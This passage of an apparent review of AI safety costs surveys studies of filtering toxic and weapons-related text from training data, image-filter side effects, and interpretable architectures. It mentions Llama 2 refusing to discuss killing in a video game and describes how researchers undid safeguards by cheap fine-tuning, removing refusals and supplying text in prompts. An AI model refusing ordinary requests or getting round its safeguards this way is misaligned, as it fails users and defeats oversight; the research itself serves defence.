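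A toxicity classifier scores the whole text instead. The best known is Perspective, made by Google's sister company Jigsaw. It estimates on a scale from 0 to 1 how likely readers are to find a text rude or disrespectful. It was trained on online comments that people had labelled, and this data biases its scores. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, explain that many toxic comments attack minorities, so the classifier learns to associate words such as "gay" and "Muslim" with toxicity, even in harmless text. Labellers who don't know African American English also tend to mistake it for abuse. Llama 2's refusal to discuss killing in a video game probably had a similar cause.

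Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, tried a third method at the AI company Cohere. They wrote short statements typical of the rhetoric they wanted to remove, such as "Antifa is anti-American." They then placed each statement after the opening of every page, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters calculated how likely it was to come next:

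remove page d if log p(t | d) > −4 for any statement t

The method relies on a racist statement being a more natural continuation of a racist page than of a recipe. But it also flagged harmless pages, including a website's rules asking commenters to avoid hateful material. Human evaluators judged 83% of the text it proposed to remove harmless and 9% harmful. Most of the remaining 8% discussed or opposed hateful views. If these proportions hold for the 3.7% of pages that the method removed in the end, it caught about a third of the harmful pages in the training data.

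### An early claim of a slight loss

Ngo and colleagues trained models with 355 million parameters on three versions of their data. They reported that filtering made the models generate less harmful text, with a "marginal decrease" in performance.

| Training data | Lambada (word prediction) | Perplexity on a second test (lower is better) | Maximum toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 67.99% | 41.26 | 0.93 |
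| Word list only | 62.19% | 46.68 | 0.88 |
| Word list and likelihood filter | 67.54% | 43.49 | 0.78 |

The claim is true of the last row, but the second row makes the result hard to interpret. Filtering with the word list lowered the Lambada score by nearly 6 points, and removing still more text restored almost all of them. Ngo and colleagues attribute the recovery to the higher quality of the remaining data. The word-list model may instead have had an unlucky training run, since four further models that combined the list with a single statement all scored between 67% and 69%. But the word list probably does cause some loss, because it also lowered the score of a model with 128 million parameters by 2.8 points.

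They also suggested that the tests favor toxicity, since 2.3% of the examples in the second test contained a listed word. But when they removed such examples from both tests, the filtered model trailed by about as much as before.

### Text by and about minority groups

Xu and colleagues tested whether detoxifying GPT-2 medium, a model with about 355 million parameters, harmed its performance more on some people's language than on others'. They fine-tuned the model on harmless comments or steered it away from toxicity as it generated text, rather than filtering its pretraining data, but they used the same kind of labels that filters rely on. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Crowdworkers also found that the altered models went off topic more when continuing tweets in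 African American English.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested pretraining filters at DeepMind. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 after removing documents above a chosen Perspective score. The third column below shows how often Perspective rated at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt as toxic. The last two columns give the prediction error per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

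| Documents removed | Data left | Toxic continuation | Error on the least toxic text | Error on the most toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The mildest filter produced more than half of the improvement and barely affected performance on ordinary text. The strictest filter discarded another 35% of the data to gain 3 points, and caused most of the loss in performance. Its model predicted text about as badly as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size (417 million parameters), and its Lambada score fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. But readers' ratings of the models' grammar, clarity and consistency changed by no more than 4%.

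Even the small gain from the strictest filter is doubtful. When people checked outputs that Perspective had scored as very toxic, they disagreed with the scores more often for models that had been more strongly detoxified. About 30% of the flagged outputs from the model trained with the strictest filter contained the word "gay".

The filters also created or widened gaps between groups. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but filtering raised the error more on text about the women. Among ethnic groups, the error rose most on text about Hispanic Americans. It also rose more on tweets in African American English, a dialect that makes up 0.07% of C4's documents, than on tweets in white-aligned English.

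Welbl and colleagues also tried leaving the training data unfiltered and using a classifier to check up to four drafts of each continuation. This cut the rate of toxic continuations from 44% to 5%, a much larger reduction than any of their data filters achieved. The method needs extra computation for every continuation, and a biased classifier will still reject harmless drafts.

### Toxic text is not bad text

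In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of filtering on more practical tasks. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on differently filtered versions of C4, fine-tuned each on sets of questions from many fields, and compared them with a model trained on the unfiltered dataset. Their starting version of C4 had not been filtered with the word list, so their thresholds don't match those of Welbl and colleagues.

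| Documents removed | Data left | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

Stricter filters made the models write less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it, which matters to anyone who wants to use a model for moderation. Longpre and colleagues caution that the loss in question answering may come from having less data of any kind, but this is probably not the whole explanation. Their filter for low-quality text removed 54% of C4 and still improved question answering by 0.7%, so the choice of text seems to matter more than the amount. They had the resources for only one run per setting, so the smallest differences may be noise.

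Part of the reason is that toxic documents are often well written. In the Pile, another large dataset, books had the most profanity and sexual content and were also among the best-written sources, so a filter that removes strong language also removes novels.

This doesn't settle whether developers should filter. Longpre and colleagues cite papers on both sides. Luccioni and Viviano (2021) found so much hate speech and explicit material left in C4 that they recommended stronger filters, while *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* recommended against filtering because of its effect on minority communities' text. Longpre and colleagues advised developers to preserve a model's ability to recognise toxicity and rely on later training to stop it from writing toxic text.

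### Why some toxic data can help

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that advice in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained 1-billion-parameter versions of OLMo on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the total, and they trained each version twice.

Their explanation starts from the fact that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so some concepts must share directions in its activations. They define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other:

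entanglement of i = maximum over other concepts j of |v(i) · v(j)|

Here each v is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1. If toxicity overlaps with medical vocabulary by 0.8, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also pushes them 0.8 units away from medical vocabulary. In a toy network with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, rare concepts overlapped most with others, and more examples of a concept gave it a more distinct direction. A model trained on little toxic text may therefore be hard to steer away from toxicity without damaging something else.

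The table compares the model trained on clean data with the one trained on data that was 10% 4chan text. Toxicity scores range from 0 to 100, and prediction error is measured on ordinary web text.

| Treatment | Clean: toxicity | Clean: error | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 3.23 |
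| Direct preference optimization | 38.86 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 2.73 |

Canale defines the alignment tax at a fixed level of safety, so the models are compared here with toxicity below 20. The clean model needs strong steering to reach that level, which raises its error by 0.28. The model trained with some 4chan text needs only weak steering, and its error ends up 0.05 above that of the unsteered clean model. Once 4chan text exceeded 10% of the training data, adding more made the steered models more toxic again.

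Li and colleagues tested one small model and one extreme source of toxic data, which is too little to support their claim of a "definitive answer" on whether to filter such data. The benefit of leaving it in also depends on how the model is treated afterward. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced toxicity to 39.27 in the model trained on clean data and 37.62 in the one trained with toxic data, hardly a difference. Without any treatment, the model trained with toxic data is the more toxic of the two. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can't judge a filter by testing the base model alone.

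The result may not carry over to dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford argue that a model trained without a subject such as medicine can easily learn to decline questions about it, because it only has to tell unfamiliar material from familiar. Recognising toxicity is harder, since the same word can be abusive in one sentence and harmless in another.

### Missing women in DALL·E 2

Image filters caused a similar problem. OpenAI trained classifiers to find violent and sexual images among DALL·E 2's hundreds of millions of training pictures, and set them to catch nearly all such images, accepting many false positives. The classifiers removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

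To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit material. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy generated more men than women, and the filtered one generated almost only men. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the training captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might be biased too.

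Its remedy was to give more weight to images of the kinds that the filter had thinned out. If a filter removes 75% of dog pictures and 50% of cat pictures from an even mix, a third of what remains is dogs, and counting each dog twice restores the balance. OpenAI automated this by training another classifier to guess which dataset an image came from:

weight of an image = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

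An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1% of their original values. Reweighting corrected the proportions, but it can't replace what the model would have learned from the removed images. OpenAI's account includes no measure of how filtering affected image quality.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and its quick reversal

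Stability AI released version 2.0 of its open image generator in November 2022. The announcement, *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, mentioned a filter for adult content but no drawback. According to a model card on Hugging Face, the filter was strict, with a threshold of only 0.1 for the estimated probability that an image was unsafe.

Users immediately complained that it was harder to generate explicit images and images of celebrities, and that they could no longer imitate particular artists (Fortune, 2022). Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, said that only the loss of explicit images came from filtering, and that the other changes came from how the new version encoded data. He defended the filter by saying that a model able to draw both children and pornography was too dangerous to release.

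However, Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had also "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Architecture and landscapes had improved. Version 2.1 loosened the filter by raising its threshold from 0.1 to 0.98. By the company's account, the new version drew anatomy and hands better, and the filter still removed adult content. For the lower-resolution model, this took another 220,000 training steps on top of the original 1.4 million.

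Schramowski (2023) reports in *Safe Latent Diffusion* that steering Stable Diffusion 1.4 away from inappropriate content during image generation worked better than version 2's strict training-data filter alone. Combining the two worked best.

### Where the work moved

The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that OpenAI also replaced broad filters for sex and violence with narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This gave OpenAI more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women, but made OpenAI rely more on other safeguards. An early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce nudity, and sometimes produced suggestive images from innocent requests, such as one for a picnic in a park. OpenAI added classifiers for prompts and finished images, which also produce false positives. On one internal test, the image classifier caught 88.1%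 of the racy images and wrongly flagged 10.4% of the others.

Developers of language models have kept filtering too. In January 2026, *Alignment Pretraining* still called the removal of toxic data the "standard paradigm", though the work it cites for this dates from 2021 to 2024. In its experiments, adding documents about well-behaved AI improved a model's conduct more than removing discussion of misbehaving AI did. Developers who use RLHF and refusal training to control what an assistant writes have less need for a strict toxicity filter, and a mild one does little harm to performance on ordinary text.

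Later training is a poor way to make up for a filter that removes much of the text from certain dialects and communities. Longpre and colleagues found that fine-tuning could reduce the effects of pretraining choices but not eliminate them. OpenAI's reweighting addresses the same problem for images, but it works only if some examples remain after filtering, and C4 had very little African American English to begin with.

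## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

Filtering out weapons knowledge differs from filtering out toxic text because the dangerous facts are rare and mixed in with facts that doctors and biologists use every day. In August 2025, two research groups reported that they had filtered such knowledge out of training data with no measurable loss of other capabilities. Yet in 2026 an Anthropic employee explained why the company had decided against relying on this method for chemical and biological weapons. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the researchers and the employee had filters of different strengths in mind.

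### How a modern filter works

A pretraining dataset can contain hundreds of millions of documents, so having a large language model read them all is too expensive. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a cheap test on every document and a more careful one only on those it flagged. The team came from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

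The low-compute filter was a text search for key terms, which the researchers had a Llama model extract from the 24,453 biology documents in the forget set of WMDP, the test of dangerous knowledge used in unlearning research. A program searched every training document for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the documents.

Many of the remaining documents were harmless, since even a guide to washing vegetables may mention pathogens. A small language model estimated the probability that each document contained knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The researchers had trained this classifier on about 198,000 labelled examples, including ordinary biology, so that it would learn to distinguish harmless text from dangerous text. They removed the documents that scored above a chosen threshold.

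Removing documents leaves a dataset with less text, particularly about biology. The researchers replaced the lost text with extra copies of documents that the word list had flagged but the classifier had approved. O'Brien later said that replacing the removed text with general biology prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

Running the classifier took 0.83% of the compute used to train the model. Without the word list, the classifier would have had to process about twelve times as many documents, using roughly 10% of the training compute.

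Choosing the threshold is harder. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a million are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It removes 950 dangerous documents and 9,990 harmless ones. If a lower threshold catches 99% but wrongly flags 5%, it removes 990 and 49,950. Catching 40 more dangerous documents therefore means losing about 40,000 more harmless ones, most of which will come from neighbouring subjects.

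### Near-chance scores with general knowledge intact

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, enough for the unfiltered model to answer about half of the public WMDP biology questions correctly. Their two main filtered versions relied mostly on the crude word list, using it alone for the first 500 billion tokens and discarding 8.4% of the documents. For the last 50 billion, one version kept using the word list alone and discarded 9.4%, while the other added the classifier and discarded 5.0%.

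The researchers also found a flaw in the WMDP biology test, which is that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. So they used two harder versions. The first left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The second made the model judge each possible answer separately, without seeing the others. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on the second version. On the first, which was still multiple choice, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's processing of dangerous text.

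Filtered models showed no apparent loss on tests of common sense, word prediction, 53 MMLU subjects outside biology, and high-school and college biology. The researchers left virology and medical genetics out of both MMLU groups because those subjects overlap with WMDP. Unlearning did its worst damage in virology, where two models' scores fell to the level of guessing. The results support the claim that filtering spared unrelated abilities, but they don't show how much less useful a filtered model would be to a virologist.

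Filtering's main advantage over unlearning is that it is harder to undo. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. Their scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. Defences added after training failed more than ten times sooner. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, restored none of the missing knowledge in the filtered models. This matters to companies that adapt open models for harmless purposes and don't want to remove a safeguard by accident.

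The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking helped defend against this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

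### A third of very little

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) targeted knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of documents, one model on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. Few safety changes are tested with a proper paired comparison like this.

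The researchers built six kinds of classifier. One was a simple search for dangerous names, and they compared the other five on documents that language models had written for the purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written policy, did best but was too expensive to run over a whole dataset. A much smaller fine-tuned model did nearly as well and became the main filter. When the researchers added Sonnet as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on dangerous questions instead of lower. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones, so a classifier's test score may be a poor guide to how well it filters real data.

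The chosen filter lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, because they count only accuracy above the 25% that guessing would give:

before filtering: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance

after filtering: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance

relative reduction: (8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 = 33%

The calculation is fair, but the model's score was very low even before filtering. If the model answered correctly whenever it knew the answer and guessed at random otherwise, it knew 11.6% of the answers before filtering and 7.7% after, a drop of about four percentage points. Zephyr-7B, a small public model, scored 63.7% on the biology questions before unlearning. Someone who knew no biology would also have outscored Anthropic's model on these questions by always picking the longest answer.

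We can't tell from a model that has learned so little whether a filter would remove a third of the knowledge from a much better model. The results on harmless abilities have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in prose, programming, mathematics, general knowledge or ordinary chemistry and biology, but they report these results relative to the unfiltered model. If that model was also weak in science, there was little useful science for the filter to remove. They also picked the filter's threshold after comparing the tradeoffs at several settings, which tends to make the chosen setting look better than it is.

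### Filtering words instead of documents

If an article about water-efficient farming mentions *E. coli* once, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep the mention or delete the entire article. Rathi and Radford tried filtering individual tokens instead. In one version, the model reads the unwanted tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

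Filtering individual tokens requires a classifier that labels each one using the words on both sides, because a word like "virus" may refer to biology or computing. To get training examples, Rathi and Radford used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into recognisable features, and marked tokens that strongly activated several medical features. They then used those labels to train a much smaller classifier that needs less compute.

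The language models in the study had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to learn much about weapons. Medicine therefore stood in for the dangerous subject, and the aim was to remove it while keeping biology, the most closely related subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. For the same loss of medical knowledge, it reduced biology knowledge less than document filtering did.

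The headline result concerns what Rathi and Radford call an effective compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 times with document filtering and more than 7,000 times with token removal. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. When developers increase a model's size and training data together, compute grows with roughly the square of the number of parameters. A 1.8-billion-parameter model with a slowdown of 30 therefore predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. With a slowdown of 7,000, it does about as well as an unfiltered model with 21 million.

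That last size is well below the smallest model in the experiment, so the 7,000 appears to depend on extrapolation. A large slowdown can also mean a fairly modest difference in prediction error, because error falls slowly as compute rises. If each tenfold increase in compute lowered the error by 10%, a slowdown of 7,000 would make the error 50% higher, and a slowdown of 30 would make it 17% higher. The ranking of the two methods is much more certain than the size of the gap between them.

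### Do filters work better on larger models?

Rathi and Radford found that both kinds of filtering had a larger effect as models grew. This is encouraging, since most safety changes that seem to have few drawbacks on small models have to be tested again on large ones. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others.

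*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, and the same ability could help someone design a more dangerous virus. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. They measured the rank correlation between the models' predictions about mutations and laboratory results. For viral proteins, this correlation rose by 0.196 as the unfiltered models grew, but by only 0.071 as the filtered models grew. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both groups.

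The effect of filtering differed greatly between virus families. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the correlation by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. Retroviruses were the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any loss. A filter can therefore look effective on average while barely affecting performance on some of the viruses that people worry about most.

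Fine-tuning on the removed viral proteins restored the lost performance. Larger models needed more compute, but even at 3 billion parameters it cost less than $80. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one of the fine-tuning attacks by O'Brien and colleagues would cost about $50. Resistance to 305 million tokens of fine-tuning is a great improvement on unlearning, but an attacker with suitable data and some skill could pay for much more fine-tuning than that.

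Glarou and Jaggi (2026) returned to medicine in *DETER* and measured the harm to biology more closely. The table shows results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The middle columns give the increase in prediction error on the correct answers to test questions, compared with an unfiltered model. The last column gives how much fine-tuning on medical papers a model needed to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model.

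| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Fine-tuning tokens to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million |

Token filtering and document filtering each raised the error in biology by about a third as much as in medicine. Token filtering raised the error more than document filtering in both subjects, by about the same proportion. An average over all subjects would show almost none of this, just as Yi-34B's average did not show its collapse in virology.

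The last method in the table is Glarou and Jaggi's own. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. This gave a better ratio of medical to biological damage, and resistance to fine-tuning grew with model size, which it did not do with document filtering. The model trained on filtered documents caught up after 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, about the length of a novel.

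That is a tiny fraction of the 305 million tokens in the earlier experiment, but the two attacks had different goals. Predicting the text of a medical paper depends partly on how such papers are written, which a model can learn quickly. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions about specific facts. Their models had also been trained on far more text before the attack.

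None of these studies settles what happens in the largest models. Even as the gap with unfiltered models of the same size widens, filtered models may still improve in absolute terms, as the protein models did. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also says it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering, and cites research in which language models inferred facts from scattered pieces of training data.

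### Filters in released models

OpenAI provides the best evidence from a large released model. *gpt oss*, the documentation for its 2025 open-weight models, describes filtering the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biology, with filters built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

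To see whether this had any effect, Wallace and colleagues compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in the same way. The two models were about equally good at general science and mathematics. The researchers trained both to stop refusing and tested them on biology. gpt-oss performed about as well as its general ability would predict, though the researchers had expected it to do worse. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

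This is weaker evidence against filtering than it sounds. The experiment only halved some datasets, and half of a large biology collection will still contain most important facts many times over. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the GPT-4o filters, because Wallace and colleagues don't say whether o4-mini's data was filtered the same way. The two models differ in other ways too, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result shows how little a developer may gain from a mild reduction, even one that doesn't lower scores on general tests. Wallace and colleagues also conclude, more hopefully, that if removing half of the biology text made so little difference, an attacker may not gain much by putting it back.

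Less is known about Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. O'Brien and colleagues list Anthropic among developers that had mentioned filtering harmful content, but note that none had explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the result. In an online discussion of Anthropic's position, one participant said that the company had filtered some weapons-related text from Opus 4's data, hoping to keep the model below its threshold for stricter safeguards. If so, the filtering wasn't enough to avoid those safeguards. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, which concerns significant help to people with basic technical training, so it applied them as a precaution.

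One of the tests behind that decision gave small groups of people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, a very different task from answering multiple-choice questions. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%. The ratio, about 2.5, was below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, but not by enough to be reassuring. Participants could also use Claude's research tools, so the model did not have to rely on what it had learned in training. Without the same test on an unfiltered Opus 4, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether filtering reduced the score at all.

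### Narrow filters and broad ones

In a public post in 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained why the company preferred guarding its deployed models with classifiers to filtering their training data. Wei granted that filtering is unusually attractive because if a model knows nothing useful about weapons, it doesn't matter whether someone jailbreaks it or steals its weights. But when Anthropic removed only text directly about chemical and biological weapons, the models' abilities in these areas changed relatively little, and broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought that making filtering work would probably require removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry, which would make models much less useful to scientists. Classifiers also have the advantage that Anthropic can update them when new attacks appear.

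This contradicts the tone of Chen and colleagues' report more than its figures. A loss of four answers in every hundred is a 33% relative reduction, but it is also a fairly small effect.

O'Brien welcomed the account but thought it left out too much to justify abandoning the method. Wei had not said how much harmless knowledge the model lost for each reduction in dangerous knowledge, or whether the filter was a simple word list or a multi-stage pipeline. Wei also left unclear whether Anthropic had replaced the removed text with harmless biology, or tried to repair the damage with further training. O'Brien asked whether the tests were textbook questions or realistic tasks designed by experts, and whether Anthropic had run all the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. Another participant pointed out that Wei's most important claim, about the downside of a broad filter, was a prediction.

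These objections are reasonable. Wei gave no figures or model sizes, whereas O'Brien and colleagues published their models and data. Their results also count against the idea that only a ruinous filter could work, since filtering brought one measure of dangerous knowledge down to chance while the models kept their knowledge of college biology. But their models scored only about 50% on the WMDP questions without filtering, and the tests measured factual knowledge. Anthropic wanted to prevent a far more capable model, with search tools, from helping someone make a weapon, and a filter that passed these tests could still fail to do that.

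The side effects of filtering therefore depend on what the filter has to achieve. Running the classifier takes little compute at any level. Chen and colleagues found that a modest reduction in dangerous knowledge causes only a small loss elsewhere. Removing about 8% of the documents brought a 6.9-billion-parameter model close to chance, with no visible effect outside closely related subjects. Nobody has published how much capability a leading model would lose if it were made unhelpful for weapons work. The evidence from smaller models suggests that the loss would fall mostly on neighbouring sciences. Rathi and Radford found that more aggressive filters worsened performance in general, and Glarou and Jaggi's biology results show performance falling in a neighbouring subject even when the average hardly changes.

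How much a broad filter harms a model's other abilities also depends on the subject. In the protein experiments, removing all viral proteins and their close relatives, instead of only those from viruses that infect humans, meant discarding 42 times as many entries. At 650 million parameters, this made the effect on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as large, but it did almost no harm to predictions about other proteins, which apparently don't depend on viral data. Topics in biology text are much harder to separate, because many of the pages that explain how viruses spread also explain how vaccines work.

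O'Brien suggested a two-model arrangement like the one the WMDP researchers had proposed for unlearning. A developer could pretrain one model on filtered data and give it to the public, then train a copy on the removed text for registered biologists. Rathi and Radford also think this would be reasonably efficient, because most of filtering's effect appears early in training.

### Looking up what the model never learned

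Probably the strongest argument against relying on filtering is that search tools will make it less useful over time, as Wei expected. Even a perfect filter only keeps knowledge out of the model's weights. An assistant with web access can find a paper, read it and explain it, and filtered models did something similar with a supplied abstract in the open-book test. Anthropic also tried filtering the data that teaches models to do this kind of research, but Wei said this did not provide enough assurance. To stop a model from using what it finds, a developer needs refusal training or monitoring. If those work reliably, they will also stop a model that learned the same facts in training, so the filter adds little.

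The argument is weaker when the other safeguards are imperfect. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could search for easily found dangerous information without the model. This is only partly reassuring, since a good assistant also helps people understand what they find. Rathi and Radford expect a model that lacks background knowledge to reason at greater length about a dangerous task, which would give a monitor more text to inspect. A company that controls its model can also make use of the limitation by letting only approved users search a database of sensitive papers.

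Greater intelligence could eventually let a model recover filtered knowledge, as search does. Some participants in the discussion thought a capable enough model would work out the missing facts from general science, since people originally discovered them that way. Nobody has shown a filtered model doing this. A developer could prevent it only by weakening the model's general knowledge or reasoning.

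Data filtering has fewer alternatives for models that anyone can download. Users can delete an outside classifier and train away refusals, so filtering the training data may be the only safeguard that takes real effort to undo. O'Brien made this point in reply to Wei, and some developers of biological models have acted on it. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of the genome model Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the developers of the protein model ESM3-open left out many viral proteins.

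Developers of language models also commonly filter their training data, but they don't always target weapons knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing explicit material and sensitive personal information from the pretraining data, and defers filters for individual harms to future training.

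## Architectures designed for safety

Some researchers have changed a network's design rather than filtering its training data. One aim is to make the network's workings readable, so that people can check how it reaches an answer. Another is to confine dangerous knowledge to a part of the network that a developer can delete from the public version and keep for approved users. The reported alignment tax ranges from nothing measurable to a thousandfold increase in computing.

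### Softmax linear units

A neuron in a language model produces one number for each token. Researchers would like that number to represent one recognisable concept, but often it doesn't. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to cats' heads, cats' paws and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried to discourage this sharing in Anthropic's models by changing one formula.

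The formula is the activation function, which determines how strongly each neuron responds to its input. The usual function treats each neuron separately. The new one, called SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to the neurons. The softmax raises e to the power of each input and divides each result by their total, so the outputs add up to 1. If a concept uses one neuron out of four, the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) come out almost unchanged. If it is spread evenly over all four, the inputs (1, 1, 1, 1) shrink to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). This should push the network to give important concepts their own neurons.

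By itself, SoLU made models perform like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues fixed this with an extra LayerNorm, a standard operation that rescales a layer's activations to a fixed spread. They then trained pairs of models, with and without the new design, from about 10 million to 50 billion parameters. Few claims of a low tax rest on a paired comparison this large. The redesigned models performed like ordinary ones between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size, and the figure at 50 billion parameters was 1.01. Training slowed by less than 1%.

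To measure the benefit, three of the researchers looked at text that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each and called it interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. In models with up to 40 layers (about 12 billion parameters), SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In the 50-billion-parameter model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. The researchers checked 60 neurons per model, so that last gain is from 20 neurons to 25 and could easily be due to chance.

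The fix also undid part of the benefit. LayerNorm gives the same result if every number in its input shrinks by the same factor a:

LN(a × x) = LN(x)

When SoLU shrinks a concept spread over many neurons, LayerNorm can enlarge it again. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, its weak responses were much more likely to involve unrelated text. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU may make some concepts clearer while hiding others, and that someone looking only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they had understood everything. They still thought the change was worthwhile. In a note added later, they were more pessimistic about their test, because a neuron whose strongest responses look clear may respond to a mixture of things the rest of the time.

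The claim about performance therefore held at every size tested, but the benefit shrank. No large released model is known to use SoLU, although companies rarely publish such details. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which pick out recognisable features in an ordinary model that is already trained. Even these may be less necessary than they seemed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that an ordinary model's computations can be described as sparsely with its neurons as with those features, which further weakens the case for a redesign.

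### Weight-sparse transformers

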